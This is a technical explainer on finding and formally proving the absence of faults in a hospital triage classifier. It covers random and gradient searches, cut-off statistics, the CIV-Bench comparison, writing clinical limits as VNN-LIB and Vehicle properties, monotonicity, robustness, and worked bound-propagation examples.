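A fault that fills a tiny share of the region can affect a much larger share of the patients in it, because patients' readings cluster. Suppose that for each of the eight readings, the tenth of the range that triggers the fault is an ordinary one that contains half of all patients. If the readings were independent, the fault would affect (1/2)^8 of patients in the region, or one in 256. A bound from random inputs therefore applies only to patients drawn in the same random way. Developers could instead draw the made-up patients from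 a distribution that resembles the hospital's, but unusual combinations would then be as rare in the test as they are in the hospital.

### Searching with gradients

A more efficient search uses the network's gradient, which lists how quickly the emergency score would rise or fall with a small change in each of a patient's readings. Like the gradient ascent that Pias and colleagues used, a standard search method called projected gradient descent changes the readings in small steps, but here the steps aim to lower the score. If a reading leaves its permitted range, the program moves it back to the edge. The program continues until it finds a failure or reaches a set number of steps, and it usually repeats the search from many starting points.

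Because each step uses information about where the score is falling, this search often finds faults that random inputs would miss, but it can also get stuck. Suppose the oxygen formula from the previous section, ReLU(95 − S) − 1.5 × ReLU(88 − S), must give at least 4 for every patient with a saturation of 90% or below. The formula breaks this limit at every saturation below 82%. A search that starts at 89% finds that the result falls as the saturation rises, so it moves up to 90%, the edge of the region, and stops there with a result of 5, without finding a failure. A search that starts at 87% moves down instead and finds the failures below 82%.

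A few starting points are enough when the network has one input, but a network with many inputs can have many dead ends. It can also have a failure that the search reaches only if it starts in a tiny part of the region.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) deliberately built failures of this kind to test verifiers, which are programs that try either to prove a statement about every input in a region or to find an input that breaks it. They needed networks with known faults that the usual searches would miss, so they chose random points close to ordinary inputs and trained each network to misclassify those points by a small margin. During the same training, they repeatedly attacked the network with gradient searches and taught it to correctly classify the inputs those searches found. They then discarded any planted failure that a stronger attack could still find, which left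 206 hidden failures in 26 networks.

The organisers of an annual verifier contest have since used a version of the benchmark. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every property in that version is false, so a tool that claims to have proved one probably has a bug.

The hidden failures prove that a network can break a property in a place that good searches miss. They are artificial, so we can't use them to estimate how often ordinary training produces similar ones. But part of the method that produced them is common practice. Developers often attack a classifier, retrain it on the failures and attack it again, which removes the failures that their search can find. If the next search finds nothing, the network may have no failures left, or only ones that are hard to find.

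A reported failure is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on the input that caused it. A search that finds no failure produces no such input to check. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that when two tools in the contest disagree about a property, the tool that reports a violation has to supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it.

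### Choosing the cut-off so that no one is missed

Developers could lower the cut-off until the classifier catches all 60 patients with low oxygen in the sample, instead of looking for failures. The cut-off then equals the lowest of those 60 scores. If the next patient with low oxygen comes from the same population, that patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 61 scores. It therefore has a 1 in 61 chance, or about 1.6%, of being the lowest and falling below the cut-off.

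Choosing a cut-off by its error on a sample is known to be unreliable. In the simulations reported in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), a cut-off that kept the sample error within a target did not reliably keep the true error within it. The paper's method ranks the scores of held-out cases and calculates, for each possible cut-off, the probability that the true error exceeds the target. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that this method needs a minimum number of cases. With too few, even the most cautious cut-off in the sample cannot give the required confidence.

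To be 95% confident that the classifier misses no more than 5% of patients with low oxygen, the developers need to test it on at least 59 such patients without a miss. Lowering that rate to 0.1% raises the minimum to 2,995. This is the calculation behind the rule of three, so moving the cut-off doesn't get around the shortage of patients.

Conformal triage, a related method, uses two cut-offs on the classifier's risk score. Developers choose them using local patients with known outcomes. The classifier puts new patients who score above the higher cut-off in a high-risk group and those below the lower one in a low-risk group, and leaves everyone in between for staff to assess. If the local patients are representative of future ones, the method guarantees, with a chosen probability, that at least a chosen share of the low-risk group is free of the condition.

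This is useful for planning because it gives an error rate in advance and works with any model. But the guarantee applies to the group as a whole. If 99.9% of the low-risk group are guaranteed to be safe, ten patients in every 10,000 may not be, and all ten could have a saturation below 85%. Developers could calibrate the method separately on patients with low oxygen, but they would need as many of those patients as in the table above and would still get only an error rate.

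*Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division into three groups, called SA-ROC. A hospital sets the reliability it wants for ruling a disease in or out. The method then finds the cut-offs that reach those levels on past cases and leaves a "gray zone" between them for human review. The paper applies the method to two commercial systems for detecting breast cancer in mammograms, both cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The test set had 1,000 mammograms, 400 with cancer and 600 without.

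The first system had the higher AUC (0.928 versus 0.882) and left fewer cases for people to read at moderate reliability levels. But when the researchers required that the rule-out group contain no cancers, the first system could rule out only 167 women and the second 290, a difference of 123 (95% confidence interval 87 to 150).

The reversal occurs because the rule-out cut-off at the 100% level is the lowest score that the system gave to any of the 400 cancers. One cancer with a very low score can therefore shrink the rule-out group drastically, but it hardly changes the AUC.

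Even the 100% level describes only the cases in the sample. None of the 400 cancers fell below the cut-off, but by the rule of three, up to about 0.75% of future cancers could still do so. Kim and colleagues warn that cut-offs at such strict levels depend on a few extreme scores and may be unstable, and that the confidence intervals may not fully capture this instability. They calculated the intervals by resampling the same 1,000 cases, so no resample could include a cancer with a score below the lowest in the original sample. Cancer was also far more common in the sample, at 40%, than in routine screening.

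The researchers also gave their method a policy under which missing a cancer was unacceptable. The best solution it found ruled out nobody and sent every case to a person, except those most certain to be cancer.

### A comparison on clinical rule sets

The methods above are easier to compare when someone already knows where the failures are. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?*, a June 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, introduces CIV-Bench, a benchmark whose failures are known in advance. It tests written rule sets, not neural networks. All the researchers work for Waymark, which provides medical and social services to patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

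CIV-Bench has 832 items. Each pairs a small set of clinical rules with a safety property they should satisfy, such as never lowering a patient's urgency because an important reading is marked "unknown". Some items cover one visit, and others cover a series of visits in which the rules must not, for example, drop an unmet need. The benchmark also includes artificial stress tests, which either hide one faulty rule among many irrelevant ones or check whether any combination of numbers could produce a forbidden recommendation.

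The rules break the property in 612 items and satisfy it in 220. The researchers found this by trying every possible input or, for a series of visits, every state that the rules could reach. They then compared four automatic methods: a solver, which uses logic to prove a property or find an exception; random testing with 1,000 inputs or event sequences per item; and two language models, which read the rules and gave a verdict.

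| Method | Violations found, out of 612 | False alarms, out of 220 |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | 612 | 0 |
| Leading commercial language model | 612 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open language model | 602 | 11 |
| 1,000 random inputs | 569 | 0 |

Random testing found 93.0% of the violations overall, but it missed more of them when many conditions had to coincide. It found every violation that needed four or fewer conditions, 56.5% of those that needed six, and 35.7% of those that needed twelve. The last figure is based on few items, with a confidence interval from 16.3% to 61.2%, but the decline is expected. If each of twelve conditions is true half the time, all twelve are true in one input out of 4,096, and 1,000 random inputs have a 22% chance of including one of these.

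Of the 43 violations that random testing missed, 27 involved a series of visits and 16 were in the stress tests. Random testing missed none in the realistic rule sets for a single visit, which are the closest to triage, so 1,000 random inputs may be a good test for short rules with a few yes-or-no conditions. Faults are harder to find with random inputs when a network combines many continuous readings.

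Three doctors, one each from internal, emergency and hospital medicine, also examined 30 of the items, 20 of which contained a violation. They often disagreed, but by majority vote they found 16 of the 20 and raised one false alarm. They found three of the four violations that needed four conditions but only one of the four that needed six. Random testing found 18 of the same 20, and the solver and the language model judge found all of them.

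The researchers had predicted that the solver would find more violations than the other methods, but it did no better than the leading language model. They argue that a report of no violation means more from the solver, because it has proved that no input causes one, whereas the language model has made a judgement that has been right so far. The solver was also about 2,000 times faster, taking 3 milliseconds per item compared with 5.9 seconds. However, during the study the researchers fixed a bug that had made their program report a property as proved when the solver had run out of time.

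They also tried the solver on three published guidelines, covering feverish infants, severe high blood pressure in pregnancy, and stroke. The solver proved that a faithful version of each satisfied its safety property. They then introduced a plausible copying mistake into each. For the infant guideline, they left out the limit on neutrophils, a type of white blood cell that rises with infection. The solver generated a case in which the faulty rules would send home a 22-day-old baby with a high neutrophil count and otherwise normal results.

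CIV-Bench is good evidence that sampling misses faults that depend on many conditions, but weaker evidence about triage classifiers. The researchers wrote most of the rule sets themselves, and the language models could read the rules, whereas a trained network has only a long list of weights to read. The infant guideline has 1,696 combinations of age and test results, so a program can try them all. Eight readings with 100 possible values each have 10^16 combinations, which would take more than 300 years to try at a million a second.

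## Writing a clinical limit as a property of the network

A verifier can check every patient in a region only if someone first writes the limit as an exact statement about the network's inputs and outputs. The rule "a patient with an oxygen saturation of 85% or below is always an emergency" is clear enough for a nurse. To turn it into a property, the author must also decide the lowest saturation it covers, what the network receives when a reading is missing, and what should happen if two classes tie.

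### The region and the output condition

Take an invented classifier for adults with eight inputs and three classes: emergency, urgent and can wait. The network computes one score for each class and assigns the class with the highest score. The region for the oxygen limit could be this:

| Input | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 80 | 85 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 20 | 250 |
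| Breathing rate (breaths per minute) | 4 | 70 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 50 | 260 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 20 | 160 |
| Temperature (°C) | 25 | 43 |
| Age (years) | 18 | 110 |
| Arrived by ambulance | 0 (no) | 1 (yes) |

The limit restricts only the saturation. Every other input runs over its full plausible range, so the property fails if any pulse, temperature or age can offset the low oxygen. The output condition is that the emergency score is higher than both of the others:

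y(emergency) > y(urgent) and y(emergency) > y(can wait)

Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, call a rule of this form a safe-ordering constraint. It requires the class scores to be in a given order whenever the input meets a given condition. They prefer order to fixed minimum scores because the raw scores have no calibrated meaning, and doubling all of them would not change any patient's class.

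Their main example is a network that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One of its rules is that "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The network may still recommend any of the four possible turns. A hospital could similarly write a weaker oxygen limit that forbids "can wait" but allows either of the other classes. The Emergency Severity Index rule for blood pressure in pregnancy, read as "level 1 or 2", also has this form. The higher of the scores for levels 1 and 2 must exceed each of the scores for levels 3, 4 and 5.

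If a classifier compares a single score with a cut-off, the condition should use that cut-off rather than an order between scores, because the cut-off decides the class. The earlier toy model computes a number z and turns it into a score with 1/(1 + e^−z). A score of at least 0.50 is the same as z ≥ 0, and a score of at least 0.33 is the same as z ≥ ln(0.33/0.67), or about −0.71. If the hospital later raises the cut-off, a proof for the old cut-off no longer covers the system's decisions.

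The rule covers everyone with a saturation of 85% or below, but this region stops at 80%, so a proof would not apply to a patient at 79%. For example, a verifier would correctly prove that the oxygen formula from earlier gives at least 4 for every saturation from 82% to 90%, even though the formula gives less than 4 at every lower saturation. The hospital should either extend the region down to the lowest saturation the sensor can report or write a second property for saturations below 80%.

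### The query a verifier reads

Most verifiers read one file containing the network, usually in ONNX format, and another containing the property, in VNN-LIB format. The annual verifier contest uses VNN-LIB, so several competing tools can read the same property file.

A VNN-LIB file describes a violation of the property, and the verifier looks for an input that fits the description. If no such input exists, the property holds for the whole region. In version 2.0 of the format, the core of the oxygen query would look like this:

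```
(declare-network triage
  (declare-input X real [1,8])
  (declare-output Y real [1,3]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 80.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 85.0))
; ... ranges for the other seven inputs
(assert (or (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0])
            (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,0])))
```

X[0,0] is the saturation and Y[0,0] is the emergency score. The last assertion describes a patient for whom another class scores at least as high as "emergency". A tie counts as a violation because it could leave the patient in the wrong class.

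*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the new version in December 2025, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains why the old one needed replacing. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so tool developers had implemented incompatible variants of it. It also didn't define exactly what a query means, or provide a way to specify what kind of numbers the verifier should reason about. Many verifiers assume that a network computes with exact real numbers, whereas a computer rounds at every step. Version 2.0 permits this simplification only if the query includes the word "real", as above.

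### Clinical units and scaled numbers

The query above states saturation as a percentage, which would be wrong for most real networks because developers usually rescale each input before training. They subtract the input's mean and divide by its standard deviation. If the mean saturation in the training data is 96 and the standard deviation is 3, a saturation of 80% becomes (80 − 96)/3 = −5.33, and 85% becomes −3.67.

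If an engineer forgets this step and writes the range as 80 to 85, the verifier will check patients whose saturation is between 336% and 351%. It may well report a proof, and nothing in the result would reveal the mistake.

Rounding can cause a smaller error of the same kind. The exact scaled value for 85% is −3.6667. If the engineer rounds the upper end of the range to −3.67, the region stops at 84.99% and leaves out every patient with a reading of exactly 85%. Engineers should therefore round the ends of a range outwards, here to −3.66.

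Vehicle is a language for writing such properties in clinical units. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, describe how it translates a single specification into queries for a verifier, a penalty to use in training, and definitions for a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Without its declarations, the oxygen limit would look roughly like this in Vehicle:

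```
oxygenLimit = forall x .
  plausible x and 80 <= x ! saturation <= 85 =>
    (score x) ! emergency > (score x) ! urgent and
    (score x) ! emergency > (score x) ! canWait
```

Here "plausible" stands for the ranges of the other inputs, and "score" rescales the patient's readings and then applies the network. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement for a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Its specification loads the means and standard deviations from files, so nobody has to convert the ranges by hand.

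According to the Vehicle manual, verifier queries are often extremely large and hard to read or write, and one clinical property may need many of them. Vehicle generates the queries and combines the answers into a result for the original property. If the property is false, Vehicle also reconstructs a counterexample, which a clinician could read as a patient with a saturation of 84% rather than as a list of scaled numbers.

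### Yes/no inputs, complaints and missing values

An input such as "arrived by ambulance" is either 0 or 1, but a simple range from 0 to 1 also includes impossible values such as 0.4. The problem is worse for the main complaint. Developers often give each complaint its own input, which is 1 for the patient's complaint and 0 for all the others. If each of these inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, the region includes a patient with 0.5 for chest pain and 0.7 for ankle injury, and a patient with every complaint at once.

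These extra cases matter only when the verifier fails to prove the property, because a counterexample may then have an ambulance-arrival value of 0.4, which no real patient has. A property proved for the whole region also holds for every part of it, including the real cases. Whoever writes the property can exclude the extra cases in VNN-LIB 2.0 by asserting that the input equals 0 or 1.

Some verifiers do not support "or" in the input constraints, so the author has to write a separate query for each combination. For 20 complaints, two sexes and two ways of arriving, that is 80 queries. Twenty independent yes/no questions about past illnesses would need more than a million. To reduce the number of queries, the author can try the full ranges first and split the query only if the verifier finds a counterexample with fractional values.

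Missing readings are more dangerous, because the network can satisfy the property without protecting the patient. A network cannot compute with an empty field, so software fills the gap, commonly with the median from the training data, and may set a separate input to 1 to mark the reading as missing. A patient in shock may have so little blood flow in the fingers that the clip finds no signal. If the software then fills in a saturation of 97%, the oxygen limit does not apply.

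A separate property has to cover patients with no saturation reading, for example that the classifier never assigns them the class "can wait". Alternatively, the software could block the classifier from running until someone has measured the saturation.

The oxygen region should also include cases where other readings are missing. For each of these readings, it should allow either a measured value with the marker at 0 or the filled-in value with the marker at 1. If the age and the five other measurements can each be missing, a verifier that doesn't support "or" would need 2^6 = 64 queries to cover the combinations.

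Some software instead estimates a missing value from the patient's other readings. The author can either include that calculation in the network file or let the filled-in value take any value while the marker is 1. The second option is safe, but it may produce counterexamples that the software could never create.

### Patients who could not exist

The region in the table includes impossible patients, such as one with a systolic pressure of 60 and a diastolic pressure of 150. Systolic pressure is by definition the higher of the two. If the only counterexamples are like this, clinicians will reasonably ignore them. The author could exclude such cases by adding an assertion that systolic pressure exceeds diastolic pressure by at least 5.

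The proof no longer covers readings that break this assertion, but a hospital computer may still receive them. For example, a nurse may type the two pressures in the wrong order or enter a temperature in Fahrenheit. The classifier will still assign a class to that record. An exclusion is therefore safe only if the software applies the same test to incoming data and sends any record that fails it to a person.

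Exclusions that rest on clinical judgement need even more care. An author might exclude Pias and colleagues' synthetic patient, who could speak but not move, yet a patient with a high spinal-cord injury could come close to this. Ordinary-looking ranges can also exclude too much. The region in *Vancomycert*, for example, runs from 36.5 to 40°C, so its proof does not cover colder patients, including some with severe infections.

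Restricting the region to combinations that occur in the hospital's records would exclude the unusual patients whom the test set did not cover, and finding failures among them was the reason for using a verifier.

### A margin for the oxygen sensor

The network receives a reading from a finger clip, which can differ from the true saturation of the blood. If the clinical rule concerns true saturation, the region has to extend above 85%. For example, if the sensor never reads more than 5 points too high, a property that covers readings up to 90% includes every patient whose true saturation is 85% or below.

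Real sensors have no such maximum error. Manufacturers report a root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical difference between the reading and a blood test. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports an error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones for a newly cleared Philips sensor. This is the manufacturer's claim, and older clips may do worse.

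If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a sensor with this accuracy reads more than 2.6 points too high about once in 20 measurements, and more than 4.9 points too high about once in 1,000. To catch all but one in 1,000 patients whose true saturation is 85%, the region has to include readings up to about 90%. A sensor with twice the error would need a margin of nearly 10 points, which would extend the region to 95% and include many healthy people.

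For some patients, the errors also tend to go in one direction, so repeating the measurement would not correct them. Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared finger readings with blood tests in a 2020 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*. When the sensor read between 92% and 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients.

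Race is also only a rough guide to skin colour, and few triage classifiers have an input for skin pigmentation. A hospital that does not record pigmentation would have to give every patient the margin needed for those with the largest errors.

Researchers first reported the problem nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, which summarises a commentary by Michael Lipnick and colleagues. In January 2025, partly because of concerns about skin pigmentation, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, draft recommendations on how manufacturers should test and label the devices. The draft is non-binding and is marked "Not for implementation".

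The FDA guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, lists the final version among the agency's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA expects that some devices already on sale would meet the new criteria without significant changes, but a hospital cannot assume that its sensors are among them. It would need accuracy data for the sensor models it uses and would have to revise the property if it bought different ones.

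### Patients with a lower normal range

Some people with chronic lung disease live with low oxygen saturation, and giving them too much oxygen can be dangerous. The early-warning score NEWS2 has a separate oxygen scale for these patients, with a target range of 88% to 92%. A limit at 85% would rarely conflict with that range. But with a 5-point margin, the limit would classify every such patient with a reading between 88% and 90% as an emergency, even though the reading is on target.

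The rule therefore needs a stated scope. It could apply the limit to readings up to 90% for most adults and up to 85% for patients with a documented lower target. The author would write this as two properties, one with the yes/no input for a lower target set to 0 and the other with it set to 1. If the author excluded the lung patients instead, the network could give any class to a lung patient with a saturation of 70% without violating either property.

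A property can make an exception for patients with a lower oxygen target only if the classifier has an input that records it. Without that input, the network must give two patients with identical readings the same class, so the hospital has to accept some over-triage of lung patients or apply the exception in software outside the network. If nobody has recorded whether a patient has a lower target, the cautious choice is to treat the missing answer as "no".

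### Monotonicity as a comparison of two patients

A hard limit needs a number, and clinicians may not agree on one. They may still agree that a patient should never become less urgent because the oxygen saturation is lower. This is monotonicity, and it concerns two patients at once. Let x and x′ be identical except that x′ has a lower saturation. For every such pair, and for each class k other than "emergency", the property requires

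y(emergency, x′) − y(k, x′) ≥ y(emergency, x) − y(k, x)

The formula uses differences between scores because a sicker patient can get a higher emergency score and still be sent to the waiting room. This happens if the emergency score rises from 2.0 to 2.1 while the score for "can wait" rises from 1.5 to 2.5.

A verifier can check a limit that compares two patients by running two copies of the same network, one for each patient. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) describes this technique, called self-composition, in which a counterexample is a pair of inputs. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) similarly defines monotonicity as a condition on pairs of inputs.

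Older query formats could not express a property that applies the same network to two inputs. *Vehicle* (2022), an early paper on the Vehicle language, notes this limit in the queries of Marabou, a leading verifier. Engineers got around it by merging two copies of the network into one large file, but then the file they verified was not the file they deployed. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a query can declare a second network as "equal-to" the first. Roy and colleagues expect this to make verification much faster, because the verifier can reuse results from one copy for the other.

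Monotonicity can expose a fault that a limit misses. The oxygen formula gives 7 at a saturation of 88% and 4 at 82%. It satisfies a rule that requires at least 4 in this range, but it breaks monotonicity because its output falls as saturation worsens. Monotonicity also applies to readings far from any limit, and it would expose the reversals that networks learn from treated patients, such as a lower predicted risk for severely raised creatinine than for moderately raised creatinine.

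Monotonicity cannot replace the limit, as the toy model showed, but it makes the limit easier to check. If the network is monotone in saturation, the verifier only has to check the limit at exactly 85%, since the emergency score's lead over the other classes can't shrink at lower values. In the toy model, z at 85% is −0.4 + 0.05 × (H − 80), which is negative whenever the heart rate H is below 88, so this one calculation shows that the limit fails.

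Most vital signs are dangerous when too high or too low, so their monotonicity properties need two parts. For heart rate, the urgency the network assigns must not decrease as the rate rises further above the normal range or falls further below it.

Clinicians also have to consider whether a measurement always worsens in the same direction. During an asthma attack, a breathing rate that falls towards normal can mean recovery or exhaustion. A rule that a lower breathing rate never raises the urgency would be wrong for the exhausted patient.

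### Local robustness can protect a mistake

Much of the research on verifiers concerns a different property, local robustness. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, gives the standard definition. A network N is locally robust at an input x, for a chosen distance ε, if it assigns the same class to x and every x′ within ε of x. For a triage classifier, this would mean small sensor errors cannot change a particular patient's class.

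Local robustness requires the network to give the same answer for nearby inputs, whether or not that answer is correct. Patient D, with a saturation of 84% and a heart rate of 70, has a z of −0.62 in the toy model. Changing the saturation by up to half a point and the heart rate by up to 2 beats can raise z to −0.38 at most, still below the cut-off. The model is therefore locally robust for this patient, and the proof guarantees that patient D will wait even if the readings are off by that much.

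A failure of local robustness is not always an error either. Some patients at 85.1% can safely wait, while the limit makes everyone at 85.0% an emergency. A classifier that handles both groups correctly cannot be robust between them. Afzal and colleagues examined the same problem in image classifiers. They checked by hand 695 counterexamples that a verifier had found for one network that classifies handwritten digits. By their counts, the network's answer was acceptable in 79 (11.4%), for example because a 0 had come to look like a 6. The paper gives the rate as 12.86%.

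Each robustness proof also starts from a particular record, so a hospital would need a separate proof for every patient in its data and would still have none for the next patient. These proofs are most useful for checking sensitivity to measurement noise, once the hospital has established that the original classification is right.

### Properties from an industrial requirement

*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) addresses many of these choices for a working system outside medicine. The defence company Elbit Systems and the Hebrew University studied a network that detects new wildfires in infrared images taken from aircraft. Its engineers wanted two properties: a stronger fire signal should not lower the network's confidence, and a fire above a minimum strength should trigger an alarm wherever it falls within a pixel and however much the sensor blurs it.

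Verifiers could not use either property as written, because both describe changes to a fire and the network's input is pixels. For the first property, the researchers added a layer in front of the network that takes one number, the strength of the fire, and draws a fire of that strength on a real background image. The verifier could then vary this number between 1 and 2 times the original strength. The researchers used one query for each of 2,011 backgrounds.

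The verifier proved the property for 1,134 backgrounds (56.4%) and found a counterexample for the other 877, taking just under four minutes per query on average. Engineers had already put this network into use, and the requirement it broke seems obvious.

Any drop in confidence counted as a violation, even if the score stayed above the alarm threshold, so the result does not mean that the system would miss those fires. A hospital could avoid this ambiguity by allowing a small tolerance, or by requiring only that the assigned class never becomes less urgent.

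The property was also weaker than monotonicity between any two patients. It compared each stronger fire only with the original one, so confidence could drop as the fire grew from 1.5 to 1.6 times its original strength without violating the property. The equivalent in triage would be to take one real patient and lower only the saturation. This query is easier to solve because only one number varies, but each proof applies only to patients whose other readings are the same.

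The blur property is closer to a hard limit because it requires the score to stay above a threshold throughout a region. Four numbers varied: two for the fire's position, one for the blur and one for its strength. The manufacturer's formula for the blur was too complicated for the verifier, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate it and checked that the network's errors were smaller than the sensor's noise.

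The verifier proved this property in 548 cases and found a violation in 212. In the other 1,251 it reached no answer within four hours. (These results total 2,011 queries, although the paper's description of the experiment mentions 1,698.) A triage query usually has more free inputs than this, but a network that reads eight measurements can be much smaller than the wildfire detector, which has 92,481 parameters.

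## How a verifier checks every input in a region

Once someone has written a clinical limit as a property, the verifier checks whether any input in the region breaks it. Continuous readings allow infinitely many combinations, so the verifier can't run the network on each one. Instead, it calculates bounds on the network's output that hold for every input in the region. If the lower bound on the emergency score is above the cut-off, the property holds for every patient in the region, including those with combinations of readings that no hospital has recorded.

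On a very small network, a person can do the same calculation by hand.

### A network with two inputs

This invented network reads a patient's oxygen saturation S and heart rate H. It first rescales them:

d = (100 − S)/20

h = (H − 60)/100

so d rises as the oxygen falls, and h rises as the pulse gets faster. Two ReLU units and a final sum then produce the score:

a₁ = ReLU(d + h − 0.6)

a₂ = ReLU(d − h − 0.7)

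score = a₁ − 2a₂ − 0.1

A score above 0 means "emergency". For a patient with a saturation of 82% and a heart rate of 100, d is 0.9 and h is 0.4. This makes a₁ equal to 0.7 and a₂ equal to 0, so the score is 0.6 and the classifier labels the patient an emergency.

Unit a₂ is active only when oxygen saturation is low and the pulse is slow, and it lowers the score. Training could produce such a unit from the records of lung patients who live with low saturation without distress.

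The verifier checks whether the network classifies every patient with a saturation from 80% to 85% and a heart rate from 60 to 160 as an emergency. In the network's units, d runs from 0.75 to 1 and h from 0 to 1. The verifier has to show that the score stays above 0 throughout this region.

### Interval bounds

The simplest method works forward from the inputs and calculates the lowest and highest possible value at each step.

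| Value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| d | 0.75 | 1 |
| h | 0 | 1 |
| d + h − 0.6 | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| a₁ | 0.15 | 1.4 |
| d − h − 0.7 | −0.95 | 0.3 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.3 |
| Score | −0.55 | 1.3 |

The lower limit on the score combines the lowest a₁ with the highest a₂: 0.15 − 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.55. Since this is below 0 and the upper limit is above 0, the property is still undecided.

No patient in the region has a score of −0.55. At a heart rate of 60, a₁ is lowest when the saturation is 85%, and a₂ is highest when it is 80%, so the calculation combines a₁ from one patient with a₂ from another. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, explain that plain intervals overestimate in this way because they ignore that the units share the same inputs.

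The table is still useful, because it shows which units need more work. The input to a₁ is always positive, so the ReLU never changes it and a₁ is exactly d + h − 0.6. The input to a₂ can be positive or negative, so a₂ is an undecided unit. (The research literature calls it "unstable".)

### A straight line above the bend

A better bound has to keep a₂ connected to the patient's readings. Let z stand for its input, d − h − 0.7, which lies between −0.95 and 0.3. The graph of ReLU(z) is flat up to z = 0 and then rises at a slope of 1. A straight line from its left end, at (−0.95, 0), to its right end, at (0.3, 0.3), is never below the graph. The slope of this line is 0.3/1.25, or 0.24, so

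a₂ ≤ 0.24(z + 0.95) = 0.24(d − h + 0.25)

The score subtracts a₂, so replacing a₂ with something at least as large cannot raise the score:

score ≥ (d + h − 0.6) − 0.48(d − h + 0.25) − 0.1 = 0.52d + 1.48h − 0.82

This formula is lowest when d and h are both at their lowest, which gives 0.39 − 0.82 = −0.43. The bound has improved from −0.55, but the property is still undecided.

For any undecided unit whose input lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the line is

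ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The ReLU is also never below 0 and never below z. These three lines enclose a triangle around the bend, so researchers call this the triangle relaxation.

### Splitting at the bend

The only inaccuracy left comes from the bend in a₂, and the verifier can remove it by considering the two sides separately.

If z is 0 or less, a₂ is 0 and the score is exactly d + h − 0.7. In this case h is at least d − 0.7, so the score is at least 2d − 1.4. Because d is never below 0.75, the score is at least 0.1. The property therefore holds for every patient on this side.

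If z is above 0, a₂ equals z and the score is

(d + h − 0.6) − 2(d − h − 0.7) − 0.1 = −d + 3h + 0.7

On this side of the bend, the score falls as d rises, so the network scores patients with less oxygen as less urgent. The lowest score is −0.3, at d = 1 and h = 0, a patient with a saturation of 80% and a heart rate of 60. Running the network on these readings confirms this, since a₁ is 0.4 and a₂ is 0.3, which gives a score of 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.1 = −0.3. This patient is a counterexample, so the property is false.

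The network also misclassifies everyone with a saturation of 80% and a heart rate from 60 to 70, and everyone with a saturation of 85% and a heart rate from 60 to just under 62. In total, the misclassified inputs fill 5.8% of the region. A verifier would not normally report this figure, because one counterexample is enough to show that the network fails somewhere in the region.

### A negative bound is not a violation

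Suppose the developers change the weight on a₂ from 2 to 0.5 and leave everything else as it was. The same three steps give these results:

| | Weight 2 | Weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound | −0.55 | −0.10 |
| Straight-line bound | −0.43 | −0.07 |
| Lowest score where a₂ is zero | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lowest score where a₂ is active | −0.3 | 0.025 |
| Verdict | Counterexample | Proved |

With the smaller weight, the score on the active side is 0.5d + 1.5h − 0.35. Its lowest value is 0.025, for a patient with a saturation of 85% and a heart rate of 60. The changed network therefore classifies every patient in the region as an emergency, although both early bounds were negative.

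A bound of −0.07 means that no score in the region is below −0.07, but there may be no patient with a negative score. A verifier that stopped after the straight-line step would have to return "undecided" for both networks, even though one breaks the limit and the other obeys it.

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses this weakness to build hard tests for verifiers. One design pairs units that share an input, such as ReLU(s + 0.5) and ReLU(s). The first minus the second is never negative. But if s runs from −1 to 1, interval bounds allow a difference as low as −1, and even the best pair of straight lines allows −0.25. A network can contain many such pairs, so a verifier that treats each unit separately may fail to prove a property that is true by construction.

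### Bound propagation through many layers

A practical network has hundreds or thousands of units arranged in several layers. Interval bounds get looser with depth because each layer starts from ranges that the previous layer has already overestimated. CROWN, the method behind many current verifiers, instead bounds each unit's output with straight lines and works backwards from the network's output to its inputs.

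CROWN starts by writing the score as a weighted sum of the units in the last layer. It replaces each undecided unit that has a negative weight with a line above its ReLU, as with a₂. If the weight is positive, it uses a line below the ReLU, which can be αz for any α between 0 and 1. It then writes each z in terms of the units one layer further back, and repeats these steps until only the network's inputs remain.

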